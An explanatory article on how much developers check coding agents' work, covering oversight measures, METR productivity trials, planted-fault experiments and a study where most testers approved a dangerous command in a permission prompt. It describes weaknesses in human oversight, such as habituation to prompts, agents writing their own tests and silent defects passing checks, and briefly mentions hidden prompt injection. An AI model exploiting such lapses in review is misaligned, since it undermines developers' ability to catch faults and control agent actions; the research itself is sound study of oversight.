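# How Much Developers Check the Work of Their Coding Agents

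## What it means to check an agent's work, and how checking is measured

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it over many steps. It edits files and runs commands and tests without a person dictating each step. A large language model produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions on a computer. The software then feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next action. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Older AI coding tools suggested the next line or few lines while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion.

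In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers supervise agents, cites both figures. Developers who use agents are still responsible for the software they ship. But the usual measures of how much of an agent's work they examine are poor indicators of whether they find the errors in it.

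### One small task, from request to merge

In an invented example, Ruth maintains a town library's website and asks a coding agent to add a button that lets members renew loans online. Each renewal adds 14 days. A member may renew the same loan at most twice, and nobody may renew a book that another member has reserved.

The agent looks through the existing code and replies with a plan: a button on the loans page, a function that decides whether to grant a renewal, a new database column to count renewals, and some tests. Ruth can approve the plan or correct it. This is the first point at which a person can check the agent's work, and the one that takes the least effort, because she can correct a misunderstanding here with one sentence. Requests leave a lot unsaid. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a "clarification spiral" that occurs when a model starts building without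 working out the unstated constraints: the user rejects the result and adds another request, and the next attempt contains a new misunderstanding.

Ruth's plan looks fine and the agent starts work. Soon it stops and shows a permission prompt, a message asking to take an action, in this case to run a command that alters the library's database. Ruth's yes or no is an action approval, the second checking point. Many tools also offer auto-approval, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. Reading the finished code later can't replace this decision because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code. Ruth could read every line of the renewal feature without learning that the agent had emptied the reservations table while building it. An agent can also pick up hostile instructions hidden in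 a document it reads.

Some minutes later the agent reports that it has finished, and Ruth reaches the third checking point. She has a diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. She can read it, try the button herself and run the automatic tests. An automatic test is a short program that runs the code on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. One test might create a loan on a reserved book, try to renew it, and pass only if the website refuses. Tests are quick and repeatable, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to write down.

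Coding agents often write the tests as well as the code. Wang and colleagues argue that when the same AI produces both, the tests no longer count as independent evidence. The developer has to check whether the tests capture what she meant, which shifts the effort without reducing it. Reading the diff can also be laborious. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from public software projects, Wang and colleagues found that agents' changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions, even where the agents had high success rates.

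At the fourth point, another person checks the work. Ruth submits the change as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can examine before it joins the shared code. Her colleague Owen reads the diff, perhaps leaves inline comments on particular lines, and approves it. This is what software teams have meant by code review for decades. Ruth or Owen then merges the pull request, accepting it into the shared code. If trouble appears later, they can undo the change with a revert.

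Owen brings fresh eyes, but he saw neither the conversation with the agent nor the commands it ran. Well before agents, reviewers struggled most with understanding the change, according to work by Bacchelli and Bird that Wu and colleagues cite. Now Ruth may be in nearly the same position as Owen, since she did not write the code either.

Many tasks don't include all of these points. A developer who works alone has no one in Owen's role. A developer who turns on auto-approval, skips the plan and merges as soon as the tests pass keeps only part of the third point.

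### Feeling careful, looking careful and catching the fault

Suppose the renewal feature should refuse any loan that has already been renewed two or more times, but the code refuses only when there have been more than two renewals. The website then grants a third renewal. The agent's tests cover a new loan, a reserved book and a loan with five renewals, and they all pass. A fault like this one, which gets through the available automatic checks, is a silent defect.

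Suppose three developers receive the change separately. Ruth slowly reads the agent's summary and compares it with her request sentence by sentence, but she doesn't open the diff. She finds that everything in the summary matches, and she would rate her thoroughness at five out of five if a researcher asked.

Owen opens every file, runs the tests twice, tells the agent to double-check its work, and leaves two comments about variable names. He would look diligent to anyone reading a record of his session, but nothing he did involved a loan with two renewals.

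Petra, a third developer, spends four minutes on the function that grants renewals and does not touch the keyboard. Then she tries a loan with two renewals, sees the website grant a third, and corrects the line. Her session shows a long pause, one trial and a one-character edit. She rates her checking three out of five because she never got round to the page with the button.

Ruth felt that she had checked the work and Owen visibly checked it, but only Petra's checking was effective, because she found and fixed a real fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied these three kinds of checking in a laboratory, calling them perceived, behavioral and effective oversight. They measured perceived oversight by asking participants how confident and how thorough they had been. They measured behavioral oversight by recording actions such as inspecting code, going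 back to the requirements and running extra tests. Oversight counted as effective only if the participant resolved a defect that the researchers had planted.

To check work effectively, a developer has to suspect the right problem, gather some evidence, read it correctly and end up with a fix that works. A well-aimed check can still fail at the later steps. Petra might have run the right trial but taken the message "loan renewed" as a sign that the code worked. Or she might have recognised the fault, asked the agent to repair it, and accepted a repair that did not work.

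It is also the hardest of the three to observe. To score it, a researcher must know that a fault exists and where it is, and the surest way to know is to plant the fault. In ordinary work nobody has a list of all the faults, so researchers can count the ones developers caught but can't calculate what fraction they caught. When the agent's code is correct, even the most careful reader will catch none.

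Wang and colleagues propose a broader quantity, which they call verifiability. In simplified notation it is

V = E[A(s, y)]

where s is the person's verdict on a piece of the agent's work, y is the true verdict, A is a measure of agreement such as accuracy, and E is the average over many tasks. Unlike a count of caught faults, V also falls when a developer rejects good code. It has a weakness of its own, though, which grows as agents improve. If 95% of an agent's changes are correct, a developer who approves everything unread agrees with the truth 95% of the time. An average of this kind tells a reader little about checking unless it comes with a separate figure for the faulty changes.

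### What the common measures record

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly rely on records of the work and developers' answers to questions. Many of the records come from telemetry, the usage data that a software tool collects automatically, and others come from public pull request histories.

The acceptance rate is the share of an agent's proposed changes that developers keep or, in studies of pull requests, merge. It doesn't show how developers made those decisions. A rate of 90% could mean that the agent is good and its users have learned what it does well, or that users have stopped reading the changes. In the library example, all three developers count as accepting the change, including Petra, because she kept it after fixing one line.

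Approval rates, the share of permission prompts that developers approve, are a weak measure of vigilance when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A developer who reads every prompt and never errs approves 99.9% of them, and one who approves them all without reading approves 100%. More generally, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of those that the developer catches, and she approves all the harmless ones, the approval rate is 1 − hc. When h is tiny, the rate hardly changes as c goes from zero to one. Very high approval rates and small dips in them are therefore both weak evidence of how carefully developers check. Auto-approval complicates the figure further because it removes prompts from the count, and probably not at random.

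Review time can mean at least two things. One is the time between the opening of a pull request and its merge, which includes nights, meetings and other time when nobody is looking at it. The other is the time a person spends with the change open on the screen. This is a closer measure of checking, but it includes time when the person isn't reading, and it misses anyone who reads the code in a different program. Both are hard to interpret without the size of the change, since ten minutes is plenty of time to review forty lines but very little for four thousand.

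Comment counts are easy for anyone to collect from public projects, but they capture only what reviewers wrote down. They miss the reviewer who reads closely and finds nothing to object to, and the developer who has the agent fix a fault before a pull request exists. Owen's two remarks about variable names also count twice as much as one remark about the renewal limit would have. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that any record of activity can mislead, because a quiet stretch may be active reasoning and a busy one may be superficial.

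Another method is to ask developers. Self-reports can cover what logs don't record, such as what worried a developer or why she let a command through. But they depend on memory and personal standards, so two developers who say "I review carefully" may mean different things. A more serious problem is that a developer who missed a fault doesn't know she missed it, and her confidence rests on the same judgement that let the fault pass. Self-reports are therefore a reasonable guide to developers' habits and intentions, but a poor guide to the results of their checking.

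### Longer tasks for the same readers

Checking matters more as agents take on larger tasks. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR found that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

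METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" by how long tasks take a skilled human. The evaluators have the model attempt many tasks, fit a curve of its success rate against the human time, and find the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. That length describes the difficulty of the work, and an agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than the person would. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so a developer who knows the code well might need less time.

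The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. Faisal notes that most of the human times in METR's newer set of tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

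Longer tasks give the developer more to review. Even if she could review a change in a tenth of the time it would take to write, a 40-hour task would leave her with four hours of close reading from one request, and the agent may have the next change ready before she finishes. Her reading speed doesn't increase as the tasks get longer. Longer tasks also tend to mean more work between human decisions, and usage records from coding tools show that real runs are getting longer too. A wrong assumption in the first hour then has more built on it by the time anyone looks.

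The kind of fault that remains may also change. METR's tasks mostly have clear criteria that a computer can score, unlike most working software. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance drops substantially under holistic scoring. In one of the newer tests that Faisal describes, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough. An agent that can run tests will usually keep working until they pass, so it removes many of the obvious failures before a developer sees the change. The developer is then more likely to face a silent defect in a larger diff that passes every test.

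## Timed trials and developers' estimates of their own speed

The best-known evidence that developers misjudge their work with AI comes from a 2025 study of speed. Experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had saved them time. This may also be a reason to distrust developers' accounts of how carefully they check an agent's code, depending on what the researchers measured.

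### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR, which ran the trial, paid the developers $150 an hour.

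Each developer listed real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and tried to break up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take them with AI and without it. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use any AI tools she wanted, including none, or had to work without generative AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

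The main strength of this design is that the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip. Earlier studies of real programming work counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because it may write longer code or lead developers to split a change into smaller pieces. Other researchers timed people on identical tasks and found that AI made them 21% faster in one trial and 56% faster in another, but the tasks were artificial, such as writing a very basic web server.

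The developers recorded their own active time. They counted the work that led up to the pull request, and then any changes they made after another developer had reviewed it, but not the days spent waiting for that review. A developer who rushed an AI-written change past her own inspection would therefore save some minutes at first and lose them again later, provided the reviewer noticed. The outcome was

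S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

where E is the average. If S is −0.5, tasks take half as long with AI. If it is zero, AI makes no difference, and if it is 1, tasks take twice as long.

Becker and colleagues estimated S at +0.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and in a survey at the end they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. The researchers also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and both groups were less accurate than the developers. The table converts these figures to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

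| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the work | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

In this example, the time the developers estimated and the time the researchers measured differ by 39 minutes. After weeks of using the tools, the developers had changed their estimate by only four minutes.

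### One task in numbers

One of the 246 tasks came from stdlib, a large library of JavaScript functions. Its function for splitting text into sentences treated every punctuation mark as the end of a sentence, so it split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three. The developer estimated that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it, or 25% less. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI. The developer fixed the bug in 24 minutes and spent no time on changes after the review.

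Nobody can calculate S for this task alone, because nobody knows how long the same developer would have needed with AI. It would have been 18 minutes if the forecast saving of 25% had been right, or about 29 minutes if AI had changed the time by the trial's average.

This also suggests how a developer could wrongly conclude that AI saved time. If the coin had fallen the other way and the developer had finished in 45 minutes with AI, that would have felt like a saving of 15 minutes against the expected hour, although the job took only 24 minutes by hand. To say how much time a tool saved, a developer has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, and here that estimate was two and a half times the actual time.

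Random assignment gets around the problem by comparing groups of tasks. Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

in which T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε covers everything else that made a task quick or slow. The effect on time is then S = e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The forecast is in the equation because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers had expected those to take 116 minutes by hand on average, against 106 for the others. The simple ratio of average times comes out at 34% longer with AI, and allowing for difficulty brings it down to 19%.

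The forecasts could serve this purpose because they correlated with actual time, at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. The developers also had some idea of which tasks suited AI better, though they were wrong about how much it helped overall. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

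Becker and colleagues checked whether the slowdown held up under other analyses. Because the developers had timed themselves, the researchers recalculated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings and got 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own times on the same tasks. Leaving out every developer who had failed to finish an assigned task gave 21%. However, the sample is only 16 people, and the interval around the estimated slowdown almost reaches zero. The interval becomes somewhat wider under a method that also accounts for chance in which developers took part.

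The researchers looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so may have used it where it didn't help. They already knew their code very well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were big and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. In one developer's example, a line that looked unnecessary had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. There is weaker evidence on whether practice with the tool helps. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, but after publication a second was found to have had over 100 hours, and the apparent gain disappears when both are counted.

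### Time spent on reading and cleaning up

Low reliability is the explanation most relevant to checking. The developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. When they rejected code, they either tried again with a different prompt or gave up and restored the old code, often after spending time reading and testing the new code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and doing it by hand. Another had to find odd changes the AI had made in unrelated parts of the code.

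In the exit survey, the developers reported whether they read every line of the AI-generated code they used, skimmed it, or didn't read it and only checked that its output was right. Twelve of the 16 said they read every line. All 16 reported having to modify AI code, and nine reported often making major changes, such as deleting or restructuring pieces of it. The low acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of careful reading, but together with so much rewriting, it suggests that these developers weren't accepting the code without checking it.

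The screen recordings show how developers spent their time without relying on their memory. METR paid people who could program to label what the developer was doing in 143 hours of video, to within about ten seconds. After removing broken recordings and those that didn't match the reported times, the researchers had 74 tasks left, 44 of them with AI allowed. On those 44, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4% waiting for it.

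The 9% is only a rough measure of checking. It includes tidying, such as fixing the spacing in AI code, which may not involve looking for faults. It leaves out running tests and trying the program by hand, because the labellers counted those as testing whether a person or an AI had written the code. In the library example, Petra's attempt to renew a loan for the third time would have counted as testing. The labellers also started with the shorter recordings, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review, so the sample may not represent the whole trial.

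Mozannar and colleagues had earlier found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as they typed, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. That figure is also out of date now. Comparing it with the 9% can't show that checking declined, because the tools, tasks and definitions of checking all differed.

METR planted no faults, so it couldn't measure whether the checking worked, which Dissanayake and colleagues call effective oversight. In their terms, the survey answers measure perceived oversight and the labels on the recordings measure behavioral oversight. The closest thing to a quality measure is the time developers spent on changes after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. The difference was not statistically significant, and METR's researchers thought pull requests from the two conditions were similar in quality. That is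 mildly reassuring, but the projects' reviewers could have missed the same faults as the developers.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

The slowdown measured in 2025 applies to the tools of that time and is not an estimate for current ones. The trial ended in June 2025, and most of its tasks date from that February and March. Models have changed greatly since then, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues described the capabilities relevant to AI research and development as still improving rapidly. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code, or later models.

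*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR tried to update its first trial with a second. The new trial began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The basic design was the same. Developers specified their tasks, were randomly assigned which ones they could do with AI, and recorded the time.

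For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the new developers, they took 4% less, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Each interval includes zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The new developers' smaller gain is a little odd, because the first trial gave reasons to expect more from AI on young, small projects, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference between the groups may be noise.

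METR considers the results unreliable and probably too low, mainly because a growing share of developers refuse to join a trial that requires them to do about half of their tasks without AI. Those who refuse tend to expect the most from AI. If they are even partly right, the developers who do join gain less from it than developers in general.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

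An invented example shows how much leaving tasks out of a trial can change the result. Ruth has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. All ten would take her 20 hours without AI and 14 hours with it, a saving of 30%. If she keeps three of the four tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the remaining seven would take 14 hours by hand and 12.5 with AI, a saving of about 11%. Flipping a fair coin doesn't correct this, because Ruth chose which tasks to leave out before the coin flip.

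The evidence that AI helps most on the missing tasks comes from developers' expectations. In the first trial, developers badly misjudged AI's overall effect, but they were fairly good at picking out the tasks on which it would do better. The argument about selection depends only on that second ability, so the true saving is probably larger than the measured one, by an unknown amount. METR adds that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits how large the error can be.

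Lower pay probably made the selection worse. METR (2026) offered $50 an hour this time instead of $150, so developers had less reason to accept working without AI. Some also failed to finish tasks once they learned that they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandon the long tasks, the measured times without AI will be too short, and AI will look less useful than it is.

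Agents that work in the background cause a different problem, because it is unclear which time to count toward a task. If a job takes 50 minutes by hand, a developer using an agent might spend 10 minutes writing the request, work on something else for 35 minutes while the agent runs, and then spend 15 minutes checking and fixing the result. Her active time falls by 50%, to 25 minutes, but the time from start to finish rises by 20%, to 60 minutes. Some developers told METR that they found it hard to report their time when working this way. Anyone who counted some of the agent's running time as their own would have made AI look slower than it was.

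Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions. This is one of the smaller problems, but it matters more for checking than for speed. A timed trial counts every minute a developer doesn't spend checking as time saved. Unless the quality of the result is held constant, the trial can show the same time saving for a developer who reads less of the agent's work as for one whose agent needs less correction.

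METR has since tried a design that avoids asking anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, all participants tried to speed up the same script for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic, and gave each person eight hours of active time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it doesn't measure how much faster either is than working by hand. A computer can also time the script, so the task leaves less for a person to judge than most software work does. Earlier in the year, Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to see whether they could be used to set an upper limit on the gains from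 AI.

### Asking workers for an estimate

Surveys are easier to run than these trials. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast, which is equivalent to a time saving of 67%, the measure used in the trials.

The survey also asked about the value of their work, and the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people take on different work when some tasks become quicker. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The rest of the week is unchanged, so the speed figure is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 times, even if the website has little value. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker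 productivity* describes a related gap, in which developers write much more code but don't release as much new software.

METR has several doubts about its own numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views or habits. Answers to two of the value questions should have matched but differed noticeably. Someone who says they would need two months to produce last month's value without AI should also say they would produce half that value in one month without it. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have been better calibrated, or they may have leaned too far towards the trial's result.

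The researchers also looked closely at seven people who had each given at least two value estimates of ten times or more. They found public work by two of them and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

Respondents also estimated how much AI had helped them a year earlier, in March 2025, and the median answer was 1.3 times the value. That is close to what developers in the first trial believed at about that time, since the 20% time saving they estimated means working 1.25 times as fast. In the trial, they actually worked about 0.84 times as fast with AI as without it. The survey covers different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but their similar estimate isn't evidence that the developers were right.

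Differences between the studies may explain part of the gap between the 67% saving in the survey and the 4% or 18% in the second trial, so the whole gap should not be attributed to self-deception. The trial probably missed many of the people and tasks with the largest gains, and the survey asked a different question of a different group. METR also notes that most of the relevant experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are more recent. It knows of only one study that collected both experimental and self-reported figures from the same people on the same measure, the early-2025 trial of 16 developers.

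### From misjudged speed to misjudged checking

That trial shows that experienced people can work with AI for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. This is a good reason not to accept other self-reports without an outside measure, but it does not show that developers misjudge how well they check the AI's work.

Both judgements are hard to verify in ordinary work, because a developer doesn't see how long the task would have taken by hand or which faults she missed. One participant in the first trial also said that with AI he "didn't really think about some of the problems". If work seems faster because it takes less effort, it might seem well checked for the same reason, although the developers disagreed about whether AI reduced their effort.

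But some questions about checking are easier to answer than questions about speed. "Did you read every line?" is about something the developer did, so she doesn't have to imagine how the week would have gone otherwise. Becker and colleagues had recordings they could have used to test those answers, but they report the survey result and the 9% of time without matching them person by person. We therefore don't know whether the twelve who chose "every line" did read every line.

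Developers can also check AI code carefully and still overestimate their speed, because they may overlook the minutes they spend reading it. The developers in the first trial worked on projects with strict standards, rejected most of what the AI produced and rewrote much of the rest. That care may be part of the reason they were slow. If the labelled recordings are typical, it can't be the whole reason, because taking 9% off the 119 minutes in the table leaves about 108, still more than 100.

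In its survey of technical workers, METR asked respondents what permissions they gave their AI tools and how they reviewed the results, but it has not analysed those answers. Experiments with planted faults can test whether developers overrate their checking by comparing a developer's confidence in the code with the faults she found.

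## Experiments that plant faults in an agent's work

Researchers who plant faults know how many there are to find, so unlike researchers who rely on usage records, they can calculate a catch rate. If they plant 20 faults and people find eight, the catch rate is 40%.

The share of faults that developers catch is hard to interpret without the share of correct work they wrongly reject, since a developer who rejected everything would catch every fault. The better experiments therefore mix faulty work with correct work and don't reveal which is which. Even in these experiments, participants usually check unfamiliar code and lose nothing if a fault gets through, which probably makes them less careful than at work. They also see faults far more often than most developers do, which probably makes them more suspicious.

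### Six tasks with a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues separately measured perceived, behavioral and effective oversight in 36 people working with a coding agent. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and 23 of them rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers. Each participant completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In every task, they asked the agent to write one function, and the agent edited the file directly.

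In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The function with the visible failure did not pass the supplied checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The one with the silent defect passed. Participants could hand in a function only after it passed the checks, but the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic behavior. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent.

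Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded result, or 39%. The rate varied a lot from fault to fault.

| Task | Planted silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Drops a member who attends a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
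| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

The 39% is an average over six particular faults, so another six could easily have given a different figure. The fault in the class-times task is one extra character, `<=` where the code needed `<`. It is much like the wrong limit on loan renewals in the library example. Only one person in 12 fixed it, although participants spent longer on that task than on the billing task.

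Participants with more skill in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with fixing defects, so the experiment gives no evidence that people learn to check agents just by using them a lot. However, a sample of 36 could miss a modest effect.

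A visible failure may have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit people becoming suspicious after an error and relaxing after one success. The difference held up when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 tasks came from only six people. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should also have returned to about 39%, the share of silent defects participants fixed when no visible failure had yet occurred in the round. It fell to 9% instead, and chance probably accounts for some of that drop.

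Failing checks also change the task from finding a fault to repairing one. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C programming course. Whenever the AI wrote a correct program, the researchers' software tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug. Students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt, and they more often edited the code themselves. But their instructions warned them that the AI would probably make mistakes, and the website showed them failing tests. The experiment therefore measured how well students repair code they know is broken, and can't show how many would have noticed the bugs unaided.

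### How checks failed in the billing task

In Dissanayake and colleagues' billing task, the agent had to add up each member's charges. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The planted fault made the code treat refunds as cancellations.

Suppose a member has an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40. She owes nothing, but the code gives a total of $40. A participant who reruns the example from the task description may not see anything wrong, and asking the agent to check its code may not help either. A more thoughtful participant might add a cancelled charge of $15, which tests a real requirement, but the code handles cancellations correctly, so the total is right. To expose the fault, the participant has to test a refund or spot the mistake by reading the code. Even then, she must realise that $40 is wrong, correct the refund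 rule and check that the correction works.

The researchers traced all 71 tasks with silent defects through these steps. In six, participants relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task. In five of those 40, they examined the wrong risk, as with the cancelled charge, and in the other 35 they produced evidence of the planted fault. They didn't recognise the evidence in five cases and didn't fix the fault in another four, which left 26 fixed. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

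Twenty-nine of the 43 misses happened because the participant never examined anything specific to the task. The participant had evidence of the fault in front of them in only nine. Participants' checking would have looked much better in an activity log, because they went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks (92%).

Participants spent about 62% of their time without typing in the tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with about 43% where they missed it. This would have looked like inactivity, but they may have been reading or thinking, as Petra was during her long pause over the renewal function. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished the defects that participants fixed from those they missed.

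After the first round, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. They had fixed 28% of silent defects in that round, and they fixed 51% in the second. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, but they recognised the fault in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. The feedback may have helped them choose what to check and interpret what they found. Practice could also explain the improvement, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Developers seldom get this kind of feedback, so the first-round figure may be closer to how they would do without it.

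### Confidence after a missed fault

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the finished function met all the requirements. They chose four or five out of five after 34 of the 43 misses, or 79%. When they had fixed the defect, their confidence was only 0.18 points higher in the first round and 0.28 points higher in the second. Seeing their earlier mistakes didn't make their confidence more accurate. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks was 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

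Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's checks with each other. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not spend more time or run the code more often than others. A survey that asks developers once how thoroughly they check may therefore be a poor way to find out who checks best. A developer who feels she has checked less than usual probably has good reason to look again.

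Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they recognised the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time went to fixing and retesting after they found the defect, so the averages don't show that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the defects they missed.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar problem with confidence among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Automated tests depend on assertions, so a developer who relies on an agent's tests may have to judge whether the assertions in them are right.

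In one example from the experiment, a function returns the distinct elements that two lists share. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct answer is [1]. A faulty assertion expects [1, 1], keeping the duplicate from the first list, so it rejects the correct answer. Each participant judged ten assertions, half of them faulty, and assumed that the function was correct. Participants were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the faulty ones. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases.

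The participants rejected 49% of the faulty assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent and weren't just guessing. They still accepted about half of the faulty assertions with high confidence.

Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. Incomplete, overly strict or wrong explanations made participants less accurate than good explanations did. The flawed explanations also raised confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 with no explanation. This should worry a developer who, like Ruth in the library example, reads the agent's summary without opening the code. But the experiment used assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for short functions, and newer models may make mistakes that are easier or harder to see.

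### One dangerous command in a long session

Researchers can also plant faults to study how people approve an agent's actions. The largest experiment of this kind appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. Testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behavior the vendor was measuring.

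Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, whereas Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error on the overall rate is only about two percentage points, so the doubts about it concern the experiment's design rather than its sample size.

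The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention to a harmless event after many repetitions. Review records from public projects also suggest that scrutiny falls among repeat reviewers. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at a random point. If the command appeared after a set amount of time, people who approved prompts quickly would have seen more of them beforehand. The late group would then have included more people who had never read the prompts closely.

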